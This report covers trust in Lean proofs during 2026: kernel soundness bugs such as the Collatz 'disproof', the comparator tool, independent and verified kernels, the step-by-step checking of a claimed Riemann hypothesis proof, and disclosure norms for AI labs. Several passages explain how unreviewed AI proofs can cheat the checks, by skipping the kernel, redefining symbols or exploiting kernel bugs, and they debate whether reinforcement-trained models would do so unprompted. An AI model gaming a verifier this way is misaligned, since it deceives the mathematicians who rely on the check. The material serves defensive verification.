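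*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published in September by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a case in which Lean's logic and the compiled code disagreed. The company's researchers found the problem while using GPT-5.6 to review code. When a function that cuts a piece out of a text was asked for a piece starting extremely far past the end, the logic gave an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole original. Lean could therefore prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Since a contradiction implies every statement, the researchers used it to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

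The blue check marks appeared next to this proof, but running `#print axioms` would have shown a fourth axiom, for native evaluation, which was a reason to look further. The problem was not in the kernel, and Lean's developers fixed part of it within about three hours and the rest five days later.

### Comparator

Lean's developers distinguish honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to get around the checks. They count AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as malicious. The user can't tell in advance whether an AI will cheat, and a program trained to make code compile may find a trick that gets past the checks.

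Malicious code can get the blue check marks without proving the intended theorem. A debugging option tells Lean to skip the kernel, and low-level commands can add theorems that the kernel never checked. A tool called `lean4checker` can catch these by putting the stored proofs through the kernel again. But it assumes that the stored files are correctly formatted, and it doesn't detect whether an author has redefined a symbol in the statement. Rute also mentions that an author can simply put contradictory assumptions in front of the theorem.

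Lean's developers recommend a stricter tool, comparator, for any proof that may be malicious. You first write a file called the challenge, which contains the theorem with `sorry` in place of its proof. For the `swap` theorem, for example, this would be the statement about p and q followed by `sorry`. You also list the axioms that you allow. Comparator then compares the challenge with the solution, the file that contains the claimed proof. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, lists the steps:

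1. Comparator compiles the challenge in a sandbox and exports the result as plain data.
2. It does the same with the solution.
3. It checks that everything the statement refers to is the same in both. If the author of the solution has redefined the natural numbers, the proof fails here.
4. It checks that the proof uses only the axioms you allowed.
5. It puts the exported solution through the kernel, out of reach of any code that ran during the build.

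A challenge can also leave a blank for an object. In an example from Leonardo de Moura's slides, *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the challenge requires a number and a proof that it is greater than 37, and the solution supplies 38. This suits problems whose answer is a formula or a counterexample, although a person still has to judge whether the object is a useful answer.

Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists several conditions for the result to be reliable, and two are easy to overlook. The first is that you haven't compiled the solution or any other suspicious file beforehand, because it could have altered your challenge. The second is that you run comparator from an account without special privileges. The sandbox also has to work, and the kernel has to be correct. If you switch on a second kernel, only one of the two has to be.

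Not everyone will want to do this themselves. In August, Tao (2026) announced in *Palomar* a registry of Lean-verified mathematics that accepts submissions. He wrote that checking whether a Lean repository proves what it claims is "somewhat non-trivial", especially for people who aren't Lean experts.

### Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, you get 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the conjecture is false. The proof contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and an independent checker called nanoda accepted it.

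Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that can never be true. The "disproof" had exploited a bug in the kernel. The developers had a fix ready an hour after he reported the bug, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026).

The bug concerned definitions of data types. In Lean, a type can refer to itself inside another type. For example, you can define a tree as a point with a list of smaller trees attached. The kernel translates such a definition into a simpler one and checks that. But if the definition had a parameter that it never used, the parameter disappeared in the translation, so the kernel never checked the expression supplied for it. Kumar's proof used a meaningless expression there to derive a contradiction.

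Ordinary Lean code can't do this, because an earlier stage of Lean checks the parameter and reports an error. The proof had to use code that built the definition and passed it directly to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting such code, but de Moura thinks this is misguided, because an attacker can also bypass the earlier stage by writing the stored files directly. He thinks the kernel has to reject bad definitions by itself.

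The second checker, nanoda, did check the parameter. But the old version that accepted the disproof had a different bug. When an expression took one component out of a structured object, nanoda didn't check the name of the object's type, so it accepted the expression that Lean's kernel never checked.

The developers of nanoda had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Comparator would not have helped anyone using it with the old version of nanoda. Lean's release notes say that the kernel bug can be exploited even through comparator, and advise users to update both programs.

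Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity. They found more bugs, all of which nanoda had caught, and fixed them. Again, only code that bypasses Lean's earlier checks could reach these bugs, so an honest proof is very unlikely to trigger one.

It is less clear whether an AI would look for such a bug without being asked. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has seen no AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless somebody told it to, only publicity stunts made to look that way. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, two people bet about such bugs. Max, the more worried of the two, argues that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, consistently produces models that cheat, and he sees no reason to expect an exception for Lean. Nobody has documented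 such a case in Lean, but checking a short proof with a second kernel takes so little computing that it is worth doing anyway.

You can also check whether the proof contains a mathematical argument about the conjecture. A proof that exploits a bug has no such argument, and the same trick would also prove the opposite statement. If someone claims a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, you can ask which starting number never reaches 1, or how the argument shows that such a number exists.

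### Independent and verified kernels

A second checker helps most if it was written independently and in a different programming language, so that it is unlikely to share the first one's mistakes. The Lean Kernel Arena runs many checkers on a public set of tests, including false proofs that a good checker should reject. Breitner counted 36 checkers there in December 2026.

Since version 4.35.0, Lean has included the command `lake check`, which exports a project and rechecks it with the official kernel inside a sandbox. The `--paranoid` option also runs four more kernels, described in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), and a version of the official kernel that stops if something corrupts the computer's memory.

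| Kernel | Origin | Strength or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | Lean's developers, in C++ | Had the Collatz bug |
| nanoda | Chris Bailey, in Rust | Independent code; an old version accepted the Collatz disproof because of a separate bug |
| lean4lean | Mario Carneiro, in Lean | Follows the official kernel closely and had the same bug; proof of correctness under way |
| con-leche | Breitner and Claude, in Lean | Has a formal proof that it accepts no contradiction |
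| con-ron | AI translation of con-leche into Rust | Guards against faults in Lean's compiler |

Five kernels therefore provide fewer than five independent checks. Agreement between the official kernel and lean4lean is weak evidence against a mistake in a part that was copied from one to the other, and con-ron follows con-leche's method by design.

Con-leche is the first Lean kernel written in Lean that comes with a proof of its own consistency. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof interprets each object in Lean as an object in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, and shows that every theorem con-leche accepts is true under this interpretation. `False` is false under this interpretation, so con-leche can't accept a proof of it.

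This conclusion depends on three assumptions, one of which is that the set theory is consistent. An assumption like this is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency.

Another assumption is that the official kernel correctly accepted the proof about con-leche. This is partly circular, since con-leche exists because people had found bugs in the official kernel. But the circularity is less worrying than it looks, because con-leche would accept a contradiction only if it had a fault of its own and the official kernel had also wrongly accepted a proof that the fault didn't exist.

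The last assumption is that Lean's compiler translated con-leche correctly into machine code. Con-ron, a Rust version of con-leche, makes this assumption less important. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then used a tool called Aeneas to prove that the Rust version follows the same algorithm. A bug in Lean's compiler is very unlikely to exist in Rust's as well.

On 30 July, Breitner began work with Claude on a checker that would justify every step in set theory as it ran. It handled a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use, and he abandoned it. The finished checker, con-leche, does the justification once, in advance. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes about 30 percent fewer instructions than the official kernel.

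Very large proofs remain a problem. Anthropic's Fermat proof is more than five times as long as Mathlib, and de Moura mentions a repository of over 50 million lines for another theorem. He wrote in October that the current way of running external kernels does not scale to projects of this size. Lean's developers are working on a more compact export format and on checkers that can work through a project in stages.

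`lake check` also reports axioms, but for the whole project at once, including Lean's own basic library. Artificial Wasteland tried it on a single theorem that uses no axioms, and it listed all three standard ones. You need `#print axioms` to find out which axioms one theorem depends on, and comparator to compare its statement with a trusted copy.

### How reliable is Lean?

Thomas Hales, whose proof of the Kepler conjecture led him to formal proof, explained the question of the checker's reliability to mathematicians in a guest post on Tao's blog. His formal proof took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. AI now produces more lines than that in a day, and nobody reads most of them, so the checker's reliability matters far more than it used to.

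Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, first considers Lean's logic, a type theory in which every object has a type, such as "natural number" or "proof of p". Like set theory, type theory is a response to the paradox that Bertrand Russell found in 1901, about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. In type theory, you can't write down such a set without an error.

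For mathematicians who are used to set theory, Hales points to a 1997 paper in which Benjamin Werner showed how to translate ordinary set theory into a type theory like Lean's. Werner also translated a version of the type theory back into set theory with additional axioms about very large infinite sets. Anyone who accepts set theory with those axioms therefore has good reason to accept logic of this kind. The Collatz bug doesn't weaken this argument, because it was a programming mistake in the kernel, and the logic does not permit the false proof.

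Huxiu's *陶哲轩在“害怕”什么？* (2026), a Chinese account of the post, refers to a "summer of soundness bugs" in Lean and gives the Collatz disproof as an example. According to the article, Hales and Tao's deeper worry is whether people can still understand why a proof works and whether the whole chain of checking deserves their trust. Better kernels can help make the checking more trustworthy, but they don't explain why a proof works.

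Lawrence Paulson, who helped create the proof assistant Isabelle, thinks Lean's design makes such bugs more likely. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he argues that a kernel should contain only a few basic rules. In set theory or a simpler type theory, you can construct data types and recursive functions from those rules. This is laborious, but a mistake in it can't lead to a contradiction, because the kernel still checks every step. Lean's kernel has the rules for data types built in, and the Collatz bug was in that part.

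On 30 July, Paulson added that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the other bugs found in the search with OpenAI. This is good evidence that independent checkers can work, but people had gone looking for those bugs, and the second checker also failed on the one false proof that somebody had published.

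His criticism of the design is harder to answer, and Lean's developers have partly moved toward his position. They are simplifying the official kernel. Breitner's abandoned checker also led to a tool that constructs every Lean data type from five basic ones and proves that the usual rules hold for it, much as Paulson recommends.

Paulson advises people who care most about correctness to use HOL Light or HOL4, two proof assistants with very small kernels. This doesn't help someone who receives a proof in Lean unless an AI can translate it, which may become practical. Hales reports that in January Josef Urban's project used AI to formalise large parts of a topology textbook in a proof assistant based on set theory, producing 130,000 lines in two weeks. A proof that passes in two systems with different logics would be much safer than one that passes in two kernels for the same logic.

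Other sceptics object to more than the software. In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that a theorem becomes credible through a social process in which people read, criticise and use it. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply this argument to OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, and argue that specification, regress and utility are the fatal weaknesses of automated proof.

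A formal statement may not capture the intended question. This is a real weakness that no kernel can remove. Every checker also needs something else to check it. Verified kernels don't solve this problem, but they leave much less to take on trust, mainly a set theory that mathematicians already rely on. A proof nobody understands may add little to mathematics, but that is no reason to doubt that the theorem is true.

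Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, believes claims that people have verified in Lean, but in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) he calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He doesn't think he knows an OpenAI result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. Unlike with most authorities, anyone can repeat Lean's check, which takes a few minutes on a laptop for a file like the 1,076-line counterexample. Few people have a machine that can compile the Fermat proof, so for now most have to trust Buzzard and others who have compiled it.

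## A full check, step by step: the Riemann hypothesis, November 2026

Levent Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026 as Lean code, without a paper. Within about a day, volunteers had run nearly every check available for a Lean proof, and the Lean and Mathlib communities had certified the result. Some volunteers published dated logs, from which readers can see what each check ruled out.

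### What the hypothesis states

When s is greater than 1, the Riemann zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s and so on, which has a finite value. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann worked with an extension of the function to every complex number except 1. A complex number has a real part and an imaginary part, so you can picture it as a point in a plane. The extended function is zero at the negative even numbers (−2, −4, −6 and so on), which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the other zeros have real part 1/2, so they lie on a single vertical line.

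The zeros determine how far the primes deviate from their expected distribution. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and a standard formula predicts about 78,628. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error in counting the primes up to x is less than √x × log x / (8π) for every x above 2,657. At one million that limit is about 550, and the actual error is 130. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that thousands of published results assume the hypothesis.

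### Why earlier claims failed quickly

Maier also notes that every year people claim to have proved the hypothesis, and almost all of them are wrong. Some of these claims reached the Lean community's forum. In July 2021, Fabricius (2021) suggested in *Kumar Eswaran's proof of RH* verifying a written proof that an Indian committee had approved after a year's review. Fifteen minutes later, Patrick Massot replied that there was nothing to check, because experts had known about the error for years.

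Claims written in Lean can fail just as fast, because a reader can go straight to the final theorem. In April 2025 Logan (2025), in *Lean Formalization of the Riemann Hypothesis*, offered more than a thousand lines of code for testing and said that they compiled without `sorry`. David Loeffler, one of the two mathematicians who built Mathlib's zeta function, replied about three hours later with three errors, any of which would have been fatal:

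- The last line was a definition, so the code stated a claim without proving it.
- The claim was that certain numbers on the line are zeros. It left open whether there are zeros anywhere else.
- The code leading up to it used added axioms in place of the hard steps.

Logan accepted the criticism and posted new versions the same day. In one of them, the theorem `zeta_resonator_proves_RH` had the statement `True`, which Lean can prove without any mathematics.

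In May 2025, *MENTA v6* (González, 2025) announced a formal equivalence with the hypothesis, also without `sorry`. Within five minutes, a forum member quoted a code comment that described its zeta function as a stub, meaning a placeholder.

A longer effort began in September 2025, when Washburn asked for help with a repository in which a theorem named `RH` compiled without `sorry` or new axioms (*Request build/review*, 2025). By January, Cipollina was sharing their joint work as a collection of supporting theory, with some gaps marked `sorry` (*Repository for formalizations related to RH/zeta*, 2026).

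### The release

Alpöge posted a four-page note and a 14-part Lean archive. According to Maier, volunteers who unpacked the archive counted 175,187 files and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, in about 17 million lines with no comments. Alpöge admitted that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument, and he judged his machine-written prose version too unreadable to publish. He released the proof a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, and he rejects the cynical explanation for the timing.

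Unlike the earlier claims in Lean, this one used Mathlib's existing statement of the hypothesis in its main theorem, so readers could determine what the theorem meant before anyone had compiled the proof.

### Reading the statement

Here is Mathlib's definition, with a comment on each line:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ)                           -- for every complex number s,
    (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)           -- if zeta is zero at s,
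    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1))  -- and s is not -2, -4, -6, ...,
    (_ : s ≠ 1),                      -- and s is not 1,
    s.re = 1 / 2                      -- then the real part of s is 1/2
```

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* tests the definition by removing one condition at a time. Without the condition about negative even numbers, the statement is false, because −2 is a zero and its real part is not 1/2.

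The statement excludes s = 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere. Mathlib's construction happens to give about −0.977. Loeffler's first version lacked this condition, and Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the arbitrary value had been 0, then 1 would have counted as a zero off the line, and the statement without the condition would have been false. Since the value is not 0, Lean can prove that the versions with and without the condition are equivalent.

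A reader also needs to know that `riemannZeta` is the zeta function. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), by Loeffler and Michael Stoll, describes how they built it. They proved its functional equation, which relates its values at s and 1 − s. A project led by Alex Kontorovich and Terence Tao then used their work to prove the prime number theorem, which gives the approximate number of primes up to x. If the definition were faulty, at least one of these proofs would probably have failed.

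After the release, volunteers tested the result another way by combining Alpöge's proof with an earlier formal proof to derive Robin's inequality, which is known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. Under this inequality, the divisors of any whole number n above 5,040 add up to less than about 1.781 × n × log log n. For n = 10,080, the divisors add up to 39,312 and the limit is about 39,880. The inequality doesn't involve the zeta function, so it is very unlikely that a defective definition of zeta led to it.

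### From the first build to the certificate

Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log of his checks as he ran them. The times in the table are from his *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), except for those in the last row, which are from Maier.

| Check | Result (UTC, 20 November) | What it ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | No errors; 16:43 | Missing files and code that had never worked |
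| Compare the Mathlib files with the official ones | All 8,322 identical | A copy of Mathlib with altered definitions |
| List the axioms behind the main theorems | Only Lean's three standard axioms | Gaps marked `sorry`, added axioms and native evaluation |
| Put every compiled file through Lean's kernel again | All accepted; about 18:17 | Theorems that some code had added without the kernel checking them |
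| Run the nanoda kernel on an exported copy | Accepted; 19:05, after 28 minutes | A bug found only in the official kernel, and interference from code that runs during compilation |
| Run the con-leche kernel on the same copy | Accepted; 21:19, after 3 minutes | A flaw in Lean's logic, given con-leche's own proof of consistency |
| Compare the theorems with trusted statements, using con-leche | All five matched; 21:19 | Redefined symbols that change what a theorem means |
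| Run the lean4lean kernel on every file | All accepted; about 21:55 | Little that was new, because lean4lean follows the official kernel closely |
| Compile again in a sandbox | Same exported copy; by 22 November | Tampering with the first build by the proof's own code |

According to Torres's summary of a Quanta Magazine report, Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University compiled the code after Sutherland did. By the next day, dozens of people had compiled it and obtained the same exported file.

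Some checkers stopped without a result, which is neither a rejection of the proof nor evidence for it. The version of con-leche included with Lean 4.36.0 stopped because it didn't support one kind of data type in the proof, which a newer version supports. Five files exceeded lean4lean's default limit on computing steps and passed after Sutherland raised it.

Sutherland used Claude Code to run his checks, so Anthropic's models helped both to produce the proof and to test it. The results come from the checking programs. Relying on Claude's judgment instead would have been a serious weakness. Anyone can run the same programs without Claude, using the files Sutherland published.

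The Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), came out at 13:55 UTC on 21 November, about 21 hours after Sutherland's build finished. The signatories expressed "full confidence" in the proof and certified that it met the four criteria in Buzzard's Xena post. Buzzard had published the criteria eight days before the release, so nobody could have chosen them to suit this proof. The communities used two independent tools, comparator and con-leche's comparison mode, to compare the proved theorem with Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.

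The statement lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported copy. But according to Maier, the official kernel had not finished checking the copy on the morning of 22 November, and neither had the kernel stages of comparator. Buzzard had said he was waiting for the comparator run. The unfinished runs mattered little, since the official kernel had already accepted every compiled file and other kernels had accepted the copy.

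On 25 November, Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a shorter, rewritten proof of the same five theorems, and it passed the whole procedure. The next day, Rubinstein reported that comparator had matched all five statements and that six kernels had accepted the proof in a five-hour run. He could not use the sandbox on his computers, but Sutherland got the same result in sandboxed runs.

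### The generalised hypothesis

Alpöge also proved a generalised hypothesis about Dirichlet L-functions. A Dirichlet L-function is like the zeta function, except that a repeating pattern of numbers, called a character, multiplies the terms. The length of the pattern is its modulus. One character of modulus 4 gives the sum 1 − 1/3^s + 1/5^s − 1/7^s + ..., which helps to compare how many primes leave remainder 1 and remainder 3 when divided by 4.

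The joint statement certifies only the ordinary hypothesis. Mathlib already defined characters and their L-functions, but the generalised statements are part of Alpöge's release. This is the central one, again with comments:

```
def DirichletLZerosOnLine : Prop :=
  ∀ (N : ℕ) [NeZero N]               -- for every modulus N except 0,
    (χ : DirichletCharacter ℂ N)     -- every character χ of modulus N
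    (s : ℂ),                         -- and every complex number s,
    0 < s.re → s.re < 1 →            -- if s has real part between 0 and 1
    DirichletCharacter.LFunction χ s = 0 →  -- and is a zero,
    s.re = 1 / 2                     -- then its real part is 1/2
```

The comparison tools confirm that Alpöge proved exactly these lines, but a person has to decide whether the lines state the generalised hypothesis. A quick test is to set N to 1. The only character is then 1 everywhere, the L-function is the zeta function, and the statement becomes the ordinary hypothesis for zeros with real part between 0 and 1.

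The two inequalities need more care. Suppose the author had written ≤ in place of the first <, so that zeros with real part 0 counted. The character of modulus 2 removes the even terms and leaves 1 + 1/3^s + 1/5^s + …, which equals (1 − 1/2^s) times the zeta function. The factor 1 − 1/2^s is zero at s = 0 and at points about 9.06 apart along the whole line with real part 0. The product is also zero at these points, so the altered statement would be false.

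Excluding them does not make the theorem too weak, because the usual form of the hypothesis also concerns only the strip between 0 and 1. Another theorem in the release states that an L-function has no zeros with real part greater than 1/2. It leaves out the point 1 for characters like the one of modulus 2, because the L-function has no true value there.

Far fewer people have publicly reported checking these lines than the ordinary statement. Rubinstein, of the University of Waterloo, published an explanation of why the five theorems express the ordinary and generalised hypotheses. Artificial Wasteland, written by AI agents, supported its reading with 32 small theorems about the effect of each condition, which Lean checked using only Mathlib. The lines are short and use Mathlib's definitions, so a number theorist who reads basic Lean can check them in one sitting.

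The shorter proof contains the same lines but uses a later version of Mathlib. Sutherland found that the top-level definitions are the same in both versions but some lower-level ones differ, and he has not formally checked that the versions are equivalent. Artificial Wasteland's theorems hold in both versions.

The word "generalised" is often used for more functions than these. In 1976 Gary Miller gave a fast method for testing whether a number is prime. The proof that it works assumed the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, so that proof no longer depends on an unproved assumption. Christopher Hooley's 1967 proof of Artin's conjecture on primitive roots, a statement about repeating patterns of remainders, is still conditional because it assumes the hypothesis for a different family of functions.

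### Certified before anyone understood it

On the day of the release, nobody could explain the proof from beginning to end, not even Alpöge. Tao compared it with two other results announced that day, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, listing the three by how well people had digested them:

1. Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had written a human-readable proof that solutions of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, can break down. It came with a Lean version.
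2. Alpöge and Buckmaster's proof for the Navier–Stokes equations was technically readable and followed one of the expected strategies, but it still needed proper writing.
3. The proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis existed only in Lean.

AI helped heavily with all three proofs, so the ordering doesn't separate human work from machine work. Tao expected the third to take some time to digest, although it helped that there was a human author to ask.

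The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is much more critical. The association wrote that no human being could reasonably claim to be responsible for the document or to understand it, and that no mathematician could confirm with certainty that it was correct. It values the hypothesis mainly for guiding the development of large areas of mathematics, and doesn't think a file of code advances understanding in the same way. It wrote this on 20 November, before the communities had certified the proof.

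A week earlier, Benjamin Friedman had objected in Proofs and Prompts that trusting Lean is an appeal to authority. He was writing about OpenAI's October results, but the objection applies even more strongly to a proof that nobody can read. He describes deduction as a dialogue in which a prover tries to establish a claim and a sceptic refuses to believe it until forced to. Lean automates the sceptic's role, and Friedman thinks this loses something because mathematicians come to understand a claim by trying to refute it. If you try to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points, for example, the failed attempt convinces you that two is the maximum.

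One reply is that this authority is unusually easy to check. Sutherland's exported copy is about 62 gigabytes. A computer with 50 gigabytes of memory and 64 threads can check it with con-leche in under four minutes, without running any of Alpöge's code. Few mathematicians own such a computer, but many universities do.

Mathematicians also relied on one another long before Lean. Most people who use Fermat's Last Theorem have never worked through Wiles's proof. If knowing a theorem requires convincing yourself of every step, hardly anyone knows most of the theorems they use. But some people did understand Wiles's proof, and others could ask them about it.

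The objection therefore gives little reason to doubt the hypothesis, but it is a good reason to keep working on the proof. How much the missing explanation matters depends on what someone wants from mathematics. Hales values mathematics for being consistent and for reliably supporting science, and a certificate provides most of that. Results that assume the hypothesis require only that it be true. Using the same method to prove something else requires understanding how the argument works. Torres reports that Scott Aaronson accepts the certificate as the strongest check available but expects that distilling the ideas will take years.

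### Turning the code into mathematics

Outlines of the argument appeared almost immediately. Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated guide, *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026), maps the argument's 14 components and summarizes it in three stages.

The first stage is about a weighted sum over the prime powers up to x, minus its expected value. If the hypothesis is true, this difference is, apart from a small constant, at most about 0.046 × √x, or about 46 when x is a million. The proof establishes a weaker limit for certain combinations of such sums. They stay at or below x^(1/2 + 9ε), where ε can be as small as you like, throughout long stretches such as the one from a million to a billion, and there are such stretches arbitrarily far out.

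In the second stage, a zero to the right of the line leads to a contradiction. A zero with real part 0.6, for example, would add a wave whose height grows like x^0.6. Calculus shows that a sum containing this wave cannot stay below the limit throughout every such stretch once ε is small enough, so the zero cannot exist. The last stage rules out zeros on the left, because the symmetry of the functions pairs any zero there with one on the right.

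The second and third stages resemble classical number theory, and Lean has checked them separately, with the limit from the first stage as an assumption. The first stage is the difficult one. It uses the chains of theta lifts that Claude suggested and much of the number theory of recent decades.

Rubinstein's working guide still leaves much to explain. He wrote it with Claude, Codex and Gemini, and by 22 November it had 265 pages on the case of the zeta function. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from a main inequality, which bounds a weighted sum over prime powers, and two other estimates. The two estimates follow from published theorems, but the guide reduces the main inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses and proves none of them outright. It also takes some of what it needs from the Lean code.

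The code has become much shorter. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reports that Alpöge acknowledged that his library contained unnecessary material, and that simplifying the argument was harder than he had expected. Sernau's version, which followed within days, has about 76,000 lines in a compact edition and 300,000 in a readable one, compared with 17 million in the original. By early December, nobody had published a complete proof in ordinary mathematical prose.

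### The Clay Mathematics Institute

The hypothesis is one of the Millennium Prize problems. According to Radar Digital, the prize rules require that a solution appear in an eligible outlet, that at least two years pass after publication, and that mathematicians around the world broadly accept it. On 25 November the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as active.

The Clay Mathematics Institute responded on 4 December in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). It called Alpöge's announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance" and predicted that reaching the "required state of rigorous human understanding" would be arduous. It acknowledged that it wrote the prize rules when formal verification was far less developed, but it considers their principles still valid because they concern both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding. It announced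 no change to the rules or the waiting period.

A Lean certificate therefore doesn't earn the prize, however reliable it is. If a full written proof appeared in 2027, the two-year wait would end in 2029 at the earliest. Someone other than Alpöge might write the account that mathematicians come to accept. That happened with Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, and the institute awarded Perelman its prize for that problem in 2010.

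## Credit, disclosure and the load on reviewers

Levent Alpöge could release a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without a paper because other people were willing to check it. Most people who post AI-generated proofs also rely on volunteers to check them, but few attract as many. Mathematicians spent much of 2026 discussing what claimants owe the people who check their work, and whether a company with an unreleased model owes them more.

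### Who does the checking

A model can write a long proof much faster than anyone can read it. First Proof needed 30 referees for 39 short solutions in June. At that ratio, OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would need about 555 referees.

Thomas Bloom complained to Quanta Magazine about AI papers of 100 to 200 pages. The specialist who receives such a paper would be the first human to read all of it.

Some of the specialists best able to judge such papers have stepped back. Noga Alon has given up on the Erdős problems, and Terence Tao has left the community around Bloom's site to focus on getting work done. Jacob Tsimerman, one of the nine mathematicians who assessed OpenAI's unit distance proof, announced in July that he was leaving academia to join the company. As an employee, he can't serve as an independent judge of its results.

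Checking also earns little credit. In October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard to discuss this and related problems. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that hiring and promotion committees give credit for turning a verified AI proof of a significant result into readable mathematics. The participants conceded that their proposals might temporarily increase faculty workloads. Credit may attract more readers, but a 200-page paper will still take a long time to read, so the load on reviewers also depends heavily on what the claimant does before posting it.

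### What a claimant should disclose

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which 16 mathematicians and other scholars published in June, is the most widely supported guidance for individuals. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. The declaration asks authors to include a section on the tools and computing resources they used, precise references and, where feasible, a formal proof. If they can't trace where an idea came from, they should say so in the paper. Human authors remain entirely responsible for the proof and its citations.

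In the blog post *The Leiden Declaration*, profbachman objects that the declaration's recommendations protect the culture of mathematics more than its values. This criticism applies more to the demand that results continue to appear in peer-reviewed outlets than to the disclosure rules, which help readers check a proof wherever it appears.

For companies, the main guidance comes from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its nine members include Tim Gowers, Melanie Matchett Wood and Ravi Vakil. OpenAI had approached some of them about an advisory board, and they set up an independent group instead. Hairer (2026) writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that members are unpaid and that, apart from confidentiality, nothing they have signed limits what they may say in public.

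On 21 September OpenAI said that its new model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, but it gave no details. AGMAI asked mathematicians how OpenAI should release the results and received over 600 replies. Eight days later, it published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which applies to any AI lab. AGMAI recommends that, for each result, a lab publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken, the estimated cost and the lab's reason for using AI on that problem. A lab that releases many results at once should also say how it chose the problems and how many problems of comparable difficulty its models failed to solve.

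Readers need the prompts to see how much of the idea came from a person. They also need to know the number of failed attempts. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* compared the August results to a lottery, where winning 20,000 euros with one 20-euro ticket is different from winning it after spending 5,000 euros on tickets. Failed attempts don't weaken a verified proof, but they add to the total cost of producing it. If nobody has verified the proof, they also lower the probability that it is correct.

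A single chat user can meet most of these requests in a few lines. Here is an invented example:

> GPT-6 Astra wrote the first version of this proof on my fourth attempt, in about two hours. The prompts and all four replies are in the attached file. I have checked Sections 1 to 3 line by line. I do not fully understand Lemma 4.2, and nobody else has checked it. I searched for earlier solutions on 3 December and found none.

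The admission about Lemma 4.2 probably saves a reader the most time, because it shows where to start.

### What OpenAI supplied in October

OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts a week after AGMAI issued its recommendations, and said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had drawn on those recommendations. Seven Lean experts, including Kevin Buzzard, commented on the release in a guest post on Buzzard's blog. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) found astonishing and important mathematics in the release, but also "a remarkable disregard for readers", in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*.

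| What AGMAI asks for | What OpenAI supplied |
|---|---|
| The model's name | An unnamed internal model |
| Prompts | For ten results |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | For the same ten results |
| Time and cost | An estimate in hours of ChatGPT Pro use |
| The number of failed attempts | A total of about 4,000 problems tried |
| Formal proofs as far as possible | 300 main results, for 719 remaining manuscripts |
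| A repository that no AI lab controls | Its own GitHub repository, with rules for revisions and citations |
| Thorough citations and readable papers | Write-ups that Avigad and colleagues found mostly impenetrable, and a promise to improve |
| Money for human understanding, distributed by existing nonprofits | A promise to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

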